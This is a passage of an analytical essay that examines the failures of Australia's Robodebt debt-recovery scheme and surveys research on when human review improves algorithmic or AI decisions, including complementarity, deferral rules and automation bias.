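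It knew that averaging was unreliable. In its 2014 analysis, just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts that staff calculated manually. Some differences may have been small, so this does not mean that 95 per cent of people owed nothing. But it does show that the average was not a reasonable substitute for a caseworker's calculation.

About 80 per cent of the letters sent between July and December 2016 eventually led to a debt, and critics called the remaining 20 per cent an error rate. This better-known figure made the scheme look more accurate than it was, because it counts every debt the department raised as correct, including the $5,850 in the example.

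### Four mechanisms

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues used the scheme to study how governments create, maintain and abandon destructive decision systems. They analysed 114 public documents totalling 684 pages, including official inquiries, submissions from the staff union and welfare groups, news reports, the department's statements and material from the #NotMyDebt campaign.

The researchers first read the documents without fixed categories and built a timeline. Two research assistants then labelled passages by theme, and one of the researchers separately labelled a portion for comparison. After discussing the differences, the team settled on 129 codes, which the researchers grouped into 12 themes and then six broader dimensions. Partway through, they noticed that the scheme had kept running despite many signs of failure, and they brought in an existing theory of organisational limits to help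 explain it. The theory covers limits on what managers can foresee, what policies permit, what technology can do and what the surroundings allow.

The researchers identified four mechanisms. In "directing change with limited vision", senior decision-makers saw welfare mainly as a cost and pursued only savings. The scheme's risk plan, for example, considered a shortage of resources but not the effect on recipients. This led to "limiting sociotechnical agency", in which the department took away its staff's ability to investigate and relied on software that responded in one crude way to many kinds of earnings gap. The combined system of staff and software therefore lacked requisite variety.

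The third mechanism, "dismissing destructive consequences", kept the scheme going. Ministers and managers had publicly committed themselves to it, so they defended it and made small improvements to the letters and the website. The last mechanism was "generating a societal response", in which campaigners, lawyers and courts forced the government to stop.

The second mechanism, limited agency, is the closest to the sociotechnical argument, but the sequence of events shows why it is incomplete. It explains how the department came to send so many wrong demands, but not why the department was still sending them in 2019.

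### Why the scheme kept running

Two feedback loops made matters worse while the scheme ran. In one, people who could not understand their debts rang the department, where overloaded staff had been told to send them back to the website. Some staff were not allowed to correct errors they could see. People who got no help became more distressed and contacted the department again.

A Senate committee found that people had paid debts they did not believe they owed because challenging them was too difficult or stressful. Those payments went into the same total as genuine recoveries, so wrong debts made the scheme look successful. By the end of 2018 the department was reporting about A$865 million in savings from its income-matching measures, which gave managers a reason to continue.

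Corrections rarely extended beyond the individual case. Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The department complied in those cases but went on averaging other recipients' earnings. It did not appeal, although an appeal might have produced a ruling from a higher level of the tribunal. Because the first-level decisions were also unpublished, one recipient's win did not help others. In early 2019 the department responded similarly to a Federal Court challenge, recalculating the applicant's debt to zero in the hope of ending the case.

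The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation ended up protecting the scheme. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that averaging might not be lawful. Officials first withheld this advice from the Ombudsman, then supplied it with the false explanation that the process had since changed. The Ombudsman criticised many practical faults but accepted that the system's rules reflected the legal requirements. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report against their critics.

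*Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023), a case study that also draws on the commission's findings, concludes that the government persisted with the scheme for three years after there was ample evidence against it. It recommends protecting whistleblowers better and involving two groups early: the organisation's own data specialists and advocates for the people a system will affect. The first recommendation fits the evidence particularly well. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer with no authority to change the rule, raised her concerns with supervisors in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017.

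### The rule, the staff and the politics

Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The scheme's history only partly supports him. Staff were already raising averaged debts in 2015, before the online system existed. In 2017 the minister restored a manual step before averaging, and the department later took on many temporary workers because the online system could not cope. Averaging continued, and recipients still had to disprove the result.

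Averaging also predates Robodebt, but staff had seldom used it, and when they did, they usually had other information suggesting that the person's income was regular. The department later defended its new practice by calling averaging a "last resort", but by 27 January 2017 it had used averaging on 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

Income apportionment, a separate way of allocating earnings to benefit periods, is stronger evidence that staff can apply an unlawful method for a long time. The practice dated back to 1991. The World Socialist Web Site (2025) quoted an agency document, obtained under freedom of information law, which estimated that it may have affected at least 5.3 million debts held by 2.9 million people. Some of these people may still have owed money, since apportionment may have changed their debts only slightly. The problem began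 decades before the online system, so automation cannot have caused it.

Both the averaging rule and the decision to remove staff were to blame. Under the old process, somebody had to ring employers, and the time this took limited the department to about 20,000 files a year. Averaging produced a figure without a phone call, which allowed the department to do without caseworkers on such a scale and made the promised savings possible.

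The effects of scale and income averaging multiplied, as in the formula for expected harm, so giving each a percentage share of the blame would be misleading. If the department had used the same rule on 20,000 cases instead of the planned 783,000, there would have been 97 per cent fewer interventions. If it had kept the volume but required evidence of actual fortnightly pay, it would have avoided the false debts that averaging produced. Either change alone would have prevented most of the harm, so their separate effects add up to well over 100 per cent.

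The government could have required real evidence without assigning a caseworker to every file, because software could have closed the cases where employers' pay dates explained the gap. Requiring evidence would have cost more than averaging and recovered less money, but a larger share of the money recovered would have been owed.

The scheme lasted as long as it did in large part because of decisions by politicians and senior officials. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the beginning of 2017. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had averaged debts from the online system, less than a quarter of the 433,000 people with debts that Clarke and colleagues report. The comparison is rough, because the larger figure may include debts from the staff-run programme, but it suggests that most people received their debts after the central fault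 was public knowledge.

"Political choice" covers several different things here. Ministers demanded savings and publicly attacked people who complained, but most members of the Cabinet may not have known that they were choosing income averaging. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, received a briefing paper stating that the proposal would need a change in the law. The version that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. The commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask about the contradiction.

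If Parliament had authorised averaging, the unemployed man in the example would have faced the same $5,850 demand, with fewer grounds to fight it. His loss therefore did not depend on the scheme being illegal, but the law eventually provided a way to prevent further losses. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaged earnings could not establish a debt without evidence that the person's income was steady. In November the Federal Court declared the same in another recipient's case, which the government had agreed to settle.

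Robodebt's harm had been hard to deny since early 2017, but a legal defeat ended its income averaging. This weakens an inference that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues draw from comparing Robodebt with My School, a government website of test results that also provoked controversy and two Senate inquiries but stayed in operation. They suggest that outside pressure ends a system only when its harm is undeniable. An equally harmful scheme with a sound legal basis might have lasted longer.

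The study has other limits, which its researchers largely acknowledge. Like the studies of the insurer and the naval headquarters, it covers a single failure. The researchers had only public documents and no access to ministers or other government decision-makers, whose motives they had to infer. They also finished before the Royal Commission began. The commission, which received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, found deliberate concealment where the researchers had seen mainly tunnel vision and reluctance to admit a mistake. Better information may help people with tunnel vision, but some of these officials already had the information and kept it from others.

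Removing caseworkers made a bad rule far more damaging, because it lifted the limit on the number of debts and ended the phone calls that would have exposed false ones. Bringing staff back without their old powers to investigate did little good. Clarke and colleagues go further and doubt that any automated decision is acceptable if it could cause people material harm without explanation or recourse. The Australian case supports that position for debts that depend on facts missing from the database, but it is much weaker evidence against automating a calculation whose inputs are complete.

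### Refunds, settlements and reform

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging and cancel any still unpaid. It returned A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off a further A$1.751 billion. Some recipients had owed part of the money, so these sums do not measure how much of the alleged debt was false. The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. Clarke and colleagues estimate that the scheme instead had a net cost of about A$3 billion.

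The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. The widely quoted settlement value of A$1.2 billion included the refunds. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, after lawyers for the recipients reopened the case using evidence from the Royal Commission.

The commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them. By July 2017, the responsible minister knew of at least two such deaths in which the family had identified the scheme as a factor. Neither department substantively reviewed its debt-raising in response.

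The inquiry into individual officials ended in March 2026. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. The anti-corruption commission did not refer anyone for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence.

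Reform of automated decisions has been slower. The Royal Commission proposed a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under it, people would have a clear route to a review, agencies would explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts could examine the underlying rules. The commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Publishing the rules could have made a large difference, since anyone who tried the averaging formula on an irregular worker's earnings would have found the fault within minutes.

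iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations fully or in principle. The remaining recommendation was to repeal the section of the freedom of information law that protects Cabinet documents. The commission had asked the government only to "consider" acting on the legal framework and the audit body, so it could accept those recommendations without committing to a law. The government opened a public consultation on the framework in November 2024.

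Changes to internal procedure went further. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had implemented the recommendations on preparing budget proposals and responding to the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission had recommended, among other things, that proposals state whether they needed a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. These measures make it harder to hide a doubtful rule from Cabinet, but they do not help a recipient work out how a program calculated a debt.

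Any future law will also need to define an automated decision. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, part of a Senate committee report, uses a broad definition that includes software that recommends a decision or automates part of the fact-finding. Robodebt shows why the breadth matters, because its error was in a supposed fact, the amount someone had earned in a particular fortnight. If the law covered only the final decision, a department could comply by having an official sign each demand, and the unemployed man would still receive a demand for $5,850.

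## When human judgement improves on an algorithm's decision

A caseworker who rang employers would often have improved on Robodebt's averages, because the rule was crude and she could get facts that the software lacked. Most decision software is more accurate than Robodebt's rule, and many reviewers see only what the software has already processed. Their judgement may add nothing or replace right answers with wrong ones.

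### Complementarity and augmentation

Suppose a caseworker alone gets 70 per cent of debts right, the software alone gets 85 per cent right, and the caseworker gets 80 per cent right with the software's advice. The software has augmented her work, since she does better with it than without it, but the agency would make fewer mistakes if it used the software alone. Complementarity is a stricter standard. It requires people and software together to do better than either does alone, which here means getting more than 85 per cent of debts right.

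If the law requires an official to decide, the agency cannot choose the software alone, so augmentation is the relevant measure. An agency that is free to automate can justify the caseworker's role on grounds of accuracy only if there is complementarity, and it also needs to know how large the gain is. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property, so a gain of a tenth of a percentage point would qualify even if it didn't cover the cost of the caseworker's time. The definition also allows the joint answer to differ from what the caseworker and the software each first proposed. For example, a caseworker who thinks a claimant owes nothing might see the software's figure of £150, check again, and find a debt of £40.

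More often a reviewer picks one of two answers, and some simple arithmetic then gives the condition for complementarity. Let *a* be the software's error rate, *h* the person's, and *b* the share of cases in which both are wrong. Choosing between their answers cannot rescue those cases. In a further share, *a* + *h* − 2*b*, exactly one of them is right. If the person settles on the wrong answer in a fraction *s* of these, the combined error rate is

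*b* + *s*(*a* + *h* − 2*b*).

Complementarity requires this to be smaller than both *a* and *h*. That is easier to achieve when the person and the algorithm seldom make the same mistakes, and when the person can tell which of them is right. The theory in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) uses similar quantities, which measure how correlated the errors are and how well confidence tracks accuracy.

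Two experiments show how much the second ability matters. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake in one and classified pictures of birds in the other. Both experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI. The first three rows below give the results. The last two are estimates from the formula, based on the assumptions that the errors were independent and that participants kept any answer on which they and the AI agreed.

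| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, correct | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone, correct | 73% | 73% |
| Together, correct | 69% | 90% |
| Wrong choices when exactly one was right | about 40% | about 14% |
| Wrong choices if they had always followed the better partner | about 31% | about 39% |

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI's answer over their own. In a task involving birds, participants did much better by choosing between their own answer and the AI's in each case than they would have by always trusting their own. In a task involving hotel reviews, participants would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer.

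### What experiments find on average

These researchers pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many experiments tested several conditions, which gave 370 effect sizes in total. They put accuracy, error and quality on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results, with a correction for small samples.

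AI usually helped people. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

| Combination against the better partner | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
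| People better than AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The result for creation tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although it differs significantly from the result for decision tasks. Explaining the AI's answer to participants, or showing them its level of confidence, made no significant difference.

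Results varied greatly around the average, which mostly describes one arrangement. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate sub-tasks to people and AI in advance. Their average was positive, at 0.22, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance. The comparison is also slightly harsh, because whichever partner scores higher in an experiment will tend to have been a little lucky. Most experiments also counted all errors equally, but a reviewer who lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if she prevents a few disasters.

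Those experiments are old by the standards of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, show no overall loss or gain. That might have been an early sign that newer systems were easier to work with.

Later evidence doesn't support this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53. Only 54 experiments had also measured the AI alone. In these, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to 0.20.

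The loss is not reliably larger than in the earlier analysis, since the intervals overlap and the tasks differ. For the new analysis, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers. The second agent also rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors. These results are reassuring, but the samples are small and two models can make the same mistake.

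Experiments in which people and AI divided the labour had better results against both baselines. The sociotechnical account would predict this, but the pattern is a correlation among studies that differ in many other ways. The researchers also tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

On some decision tasks, people and algorithms do perform better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order. A conventional optimisation algorithm made a recommendation, which went to a person, to a language model, or to a language model and then a person. The last arrangement scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of the other two. This gain of about 10 per cent is very unlikely to be due to chance. The people who worked without the language model still had the algorithm's recommendation,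 which makes them a demanding baseline. The result is an average across participants in only three demand scenarios, so it does not show that each participant improved on the model.

### Overrides by managers, inspectors and judges

Participants in an experiment seldom have information about a case that the software doesn't. A manager or a judge may, so overrides at work are a better test of whether private knowledge improves decisions. They are harder to evaluate, though, because an override often prevents anyone from finding out what would have happened if the algorithm's decision had been followed.

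Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Recruits hired with the test stayed about 15 per cent longer than those hired without it. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over an available green one. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions ended up with recruits who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something the test missed, these recruits should have stayed at least as long as other managers' recruits.

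Nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. The researchers partly addressed this problem by looking at green applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired later. These applicants stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. But applicants who are hired later may differ from those who are never hired. Length of service is also only one thing an employer wants, and a manager could reasonably prefer an excellent recruit who leaves after a year to a mediocre one who stays for three.

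*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a pilot in which a city's inspections department used two algorithms, one more sophisticated than the other, to rank restaurants for inspection. Both predicted violations substantially better than the department's existing approach, but the department's decisions did not improve because inspectors used their authority to override the rankings. They did this partly to serve the department's other aims, but the overrides did not produce better outcomes. The researchers also interviewed 55 departments, all of which left inspectors considerable authority over such decisions.

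This study measures violations, which inspectors record only when they visit, so a restaurant they skip has no result. A strict inspector may also find more violations than a lenient one in the same kitchen. Violations are also a proxy for food poisoning, which is what the public cares about. An inspector who skips the top-ranked restaurant to visit a school canteen might find fewer violations but prevent more illness.

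The problem of missing outcomes is most serious in bail decisions. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed an offence or missed his court date. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed this by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose two judges each get 100 similar defendants. One releases 70, of whom 10 miss court or reoffend, and the other releases 90, of whom 18 do. If the more lenient judge released the same sort of people plus 20 more, those 20 account for the eight extra failures, a rate of 40 per cent. Comparisons across many judges let the researchers estimate the risk among people whom most judges detain.

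One study found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to highly salient events.

The estimates depend on extending the pattern to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. They also cover only misconduct before trial, whereas a judge may have to weigh other things, such as how detention will affect a defendant's job and family. Even so, the study changes how one should read the other two, because an average over all managers or inspectors could hide a minority whose overrides are valuable. Identifying that minority requires a way of estimating the missing outcomes and many cases per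 person, since a ranking of staff based on a few dozen overrides each would largely reflect luck.

### Medical diagnosis by AI alone

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model simulates a panel of physicians who choose questions and tests and revise their diagnosis as results arrive. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

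Such a gap leaves a reviewer little room for error. If the AI is wrong in 17 per cent of the difficult cases and physicians in 64 per cent, and their errors are independent, the formula for combined errors implies that exactly one of the two is right in about 59 per cent of those cases. To match the system alone, a physician with the last word could choose wrongly in no more than about one in ten of these. The study did not test that arrangement, so it shows that the AI did better on these cases but not whether physicians could have improved on its answers.

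The cases were simulations. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the benchmark, describes how they worked. A second language model held the full case file and released a finding only when the physician or AI requested it. If the original file did not contain a requested test, this model generated a plausible result, because answering "not available" would have hinted that the test was the wrong one to order. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which gave away the diagnosis. A third model graded the final diagnoses, and its grades mostly matched those given by physicians.

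These checks make it unlikely that a faulty simulation produced the gap. The simulation leaves out patients who forget a symptom, look worse than the notes suggest or refuse a biopsy. The difficult cases also came from a journal that publishes them because they are unusual, and a generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not specialist teams, and the study did not measure whether anyone got better treatment. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* reports that the researchers next plan to test it on triage in an emergency department's waiting room.

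### When to send a case to a person

An organisation need not choose between reviewing every case and reviewing none. Suppose an insurer's software settles claims with error rate *e*ₐ. A person who reviews a claim costs *c*, and leaves an error rate of *e*ₕ in the final decision. If each error costs *L*, the expected cost of a claim is *e*ₐ*L* without review and *e*ₕ*L* + *c* with it. Review therefore pays when

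(*e*ₐ − *e*ₕ) × *L* > *c*.

If the software is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the reviewer is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and an error costs $1,000, a review prevents an expected loss of $100. It is worth having if it costs $40. But if the reviewer sees the software's recommendation before she starts, and automation bias raises her error rate to 17 per cent, the review prevents an expected loss of only $30, and the insurer loses $10 on each review. The review breaks even when her error rate is 16 per cent.

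The insurer should therefore measure the reviewer's error rate under the conditions she will work in, both when she sees the recommendation from the start and when she sees it only after recording her own view.

Average error rates can also mislead, because the rule applies to each kind of case separately. Suppose 750 of every 1,000 claims are routine, and the software gets 10 per cent of these wrong against the reviewer's 8 per cent. The other 250 are unusual, and the software gets 50 per cent of them wrong against the reviewer's 16 per cent. The overall averages are still 20 and 10 per cent, as before, and reviewing everything yields a net saving of $60,000. But each review costs $40, and it prevents only $20 of expected loss on a routine claim, compared with $340 on an unusual one. If the insurer reviews only the unusual claims, the net saving rises to $75,000.

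The same reasoning can justify human review where software is better overall. A physician who does much worse than the AI on average might still do better with some patients, such as those who have trouble describing their symptoms. The organisation would need evidence that the physician does better with a particular group, and a way to recognise its members before anyone makes a diagnosis.

A single figure for *L* is often too simple. Paying a false claim might cost the insurer $1,000, while refusing a genuine one costs the customer $3,000, so the organisation should compare expected losses rather than error rates. The rule also gives the wrong answer if the organisation counts only its own losses, as a benefits agency would if it treated a wrongly collected debt as income. It also leaves out any legal duty to have a person decide, and the value of keeping staff in practice for when the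 software fails.

### Who picks the cases

To apply the rule, someone has to predict which cases the software will get wrong and a person will get right. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, tested whether people or an AI are better at predicting this. Participants classified images, and the AI was more accurate when each worked alone. The participants could pass images to the AI in one arrangement, and the AI passed images to them in another.

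The participants and the AI together did better than the AI alone when the AI did the delegating, even if the participants were not especially good at the task. People gained nothing when they delegated to the AI themselves. They lacked what the researchers call metaknowledge, meaning that they misjudged which images they could classify correctly, so they kept some that they should have handed over. Dislike of the AI does not explain the result, since participants seemed to welcome its help and followed a sensible strategy consistently.

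A weak reviewer can improve on strong software if the software passes on only the images on which it does little better than guess. The reviewer then only has to be more accurate than the software on those images. Vara's breast-screening software divides the work this way, referring uncertain scans to a radiologist.

The arrangement fails on cases that the software gets wrong with high certainty. Robodebt's averaging would have produced the same figure, with the same high certainty, for a steady worker and a seasonal one. A caseworker who knows that a local employer misdates its payroll can pick out cases that the software would never refer to her, so she should be able to call in files herself. The image experiment does not measure how useful that would be, because its participants had no such outside knowledge.

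### Adjusting delegation as evidence arrives

Error rates change when developers update a model, or when employers start reporting wages differently, so the right division of cases changes too. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, models delegation as a weight that an organisation keeps revising. The organisation has an AI recommendation and another from a process that it has already validated, and it acts on

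α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × validated recommendation,

where α lies between 0 and 1. If the AI recommends putting 60 per cent of a fund into shares, the validated process recommends 40 per cent, and α is 0.25, the fund puts in 45 per cent. The weight depends on the AI's past reliability, on how uncertain current conditions are, and on what a mistake would cost. Dixon keeps the confidence that the AI reports separate from these, so that a model cannot gain much authority just by sounding sure.

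Dixon compared this adaptive policy with five simpler ones, including a fixed weight and a confidence threshold, on simulated data and in a replay of past markets. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly fell back on the validated process did best. The adaptive policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. However, the policies were scored on the same objective that the adaptive policy tries to maximise, which gives it an advantage. Nobody has yet shown that managers would follow the adaptive policy. A weighted average also suits a portfolio better than a yes-or-no decision such as bail.

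For decisions of that kind, an organisation can update its estimate of the error rate instead and reapply the deferral rule. Suppose the insurer treats its initial 20 per cent estimate as equivalent to finding 10 errors in 50 claims. It then checks 50 claims and finds three errors, so the estimate falls to 13 in 100. With a reviewer who errs 10 per cent of the time, a review now prevents $30 of expected loss and is no longer worth its $40 cost. If the next 50 checks turn up 12 errors, the estimate rises to 25 in 150, or about 17 per cent. A review would then prevent about $67 of expected loss, so the insurer should start reviewing again.

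Even then the estimate lags, since the latest batch had an error rate of 24 per cent. Giving older claims less weight would speed up the response, but an unlucky batch would then trigger unnecessary reviews. Either way, the insurer has to keep checking a random sample of claims after it stops routine review, including those the software settled with complete confidence. If it checks only the claims that customers dispute, it will learn a good deal about wrongful refusals but almost nothing about the false claims it paid.

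## Human oversight in name and in fact

Sending a case to a person improves the decision only if she can tell whether the software is wrong and can do something about it. A system has a human in the loop if a person must act before a decision takes effect, or regularly audits and corrects the software. On paper, someone who approves everything in her queue meets that definition. Lawmakers nevertheless rely on human oversight to protect people from bad automated decisions, so it matters how often the person can recognise errors and act on them.

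### What a reviewer needs

To have real authority over a case, a reviewer needs information that the software lacks, the competence to interpret it and the time to use it. She also needs permission to override the output and protection from being penalised when she does. To prevent the same error from recurring, she needs a way to change how the software handles later cases.

The table applies this list to an invented reviewer who approves 200 debts a day at the benefits agency.

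| What she needs | What she has | What the agency could change |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The claimant's name, the employer's figure and the proposed debt | Show the dates of the work and let her ring the employer |
| Competence | Training in the benefit rules, but no news of how her cases turn out | Tell her which debts were overturned on appeal |
| Time | Just under two minutes per case | Send her fewer cases |
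| Permission | She may reject a debt if a supervisor signs | Let her reject it herself |
| Protection | Each rejection counts against her daily target | Credit approvals and rejections equally |
| Influence on later cases | None | Have someone with power over the rule read her reports |

The reviewer has about two minutes per case because she must get through 200 cases in a working day of 7.5 hours, or 450 minutes. If breaks, messages and meetings take an hour, 390 minutes remain, or 1.95 minutes per case. If a proper investigation, including a call to the employer, takes 15 minutes, she could do 26 a day, and the agency would need eight reviewers to investigate all 200.

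Alternatively, she could look at every file for a minute and spend the other 190 minutes ringing employers about the 12 that seem most doubtful. If the software is wrong in 4 per cent of cases, eight of the day's debts are wrong. Twelve calls would find all eight if her first look picked them out perfectly, but only about one every two days if her choice were no better than chance. The calls would therefore find few errors unless she could see a reason for suspicion on the screen within the first minute.

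The reviewer also has to justify each rejection in writing. This takes ten minutes, in which she could review five other cases, so even a conscientious reviewer has a reason to approve a doubtful debt.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) derive a similar list from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly reducing risk. On their account, an overseer is effective if she has causal power (she can change the system or its effects), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Self-control can fail because the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Intentions can fail because two jobs conflict. For example, a manager who must hire the best candidates may also have to stop the software from treating candidates unfairly. A reviewer with a target for money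 recovered has the same problem.

Sterz and colleagues suggest that making reviewers answer for their decisions could make them more attentive, but also that reviewers who must file a report after overriding the software may stop overriding it. An agency could weaken that deterrent by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where reviewers accept the software's output.

### Automation bias

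Automation bias is relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants, and discounting evidence against that output. Accepting a wrong answer isn't always a sign of this bias. A reviewer who knows only that the software is right 96 per cent of the time would be sensible to accept every answer.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. In one randomised experiment they describe, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. Participants corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and those who liked AI more also corrected fewer. An organisation can change the effort required more easily than it can change people's attitudes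 to AI. An agency that lets staff approve a debt with one click but makes them fill in a form to reject it has designed a bias towards approval into its system.

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) examines whether people defer to software more than to a human adviser. Dutch participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a written assessment from a personnel officer and a score out of ten that predicted future performance. Some participants were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Both groups were told that the scores were 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which to rely on.

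| | Study 1, public | Study 2, public | Study 3, civil servants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 605 | 904 | 1,345 |
| Followed the algorithm's score | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Followed the consultants' score | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Followed a low score for a teacher with a Dutch name | Not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Followed a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan name | Not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |

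None of the three studies found automation bias. The public treated the algorithm and the consultants alike, and the civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. But this comparison can only show whether people defer more to algorithms, not whether they defer too much or too little to scores in general. Participants who had just read that a score was 95 per cent accurate may have been wrong to ignore it so often.

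The last two rows test selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. The researchers expected it because people tend to give more weight to information that fits their beliefs, so a low score would seem more credible for a member of a group with a bad reputation. In the second study, participants of Dutch descent were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher's surname was El Amrani. The evidence is fairly weak because the result was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction. The algorithm did not widen the gap. Most of it came from participants who thought the scores came from consultants, although the difference between them and the algorithm group could be due to chance.

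The pattern reversed among the civil servants. They took the survey in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and officials who checked the flagged families by hand had wrongly accused many of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants also differ from the public in other ways, and many could probably guess why one teacher had a Moroccan name. If the scandal explains the reversal, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

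An experiment with pathologists is a better test of whether advice turns right answers into wrong ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or 7 per cent, a pathologist who had been right the first time gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, the AI's estimate led a pathologist to correct a mistake. The pathologists' estimates were still closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it.

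Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. There were 19 of these reversals with the countdown and 19 without it. But the specialists gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were hurried. In the cases where the estimate misled them, their final answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 points without it.

The 7 per cent could be too low or too high. It is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the risk when the AI is wrong must be higher. On the other hand, specialists sometimes judge the same image differently two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without the AI to show how often this happens.

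### Do lay participants exaggerate the problem?

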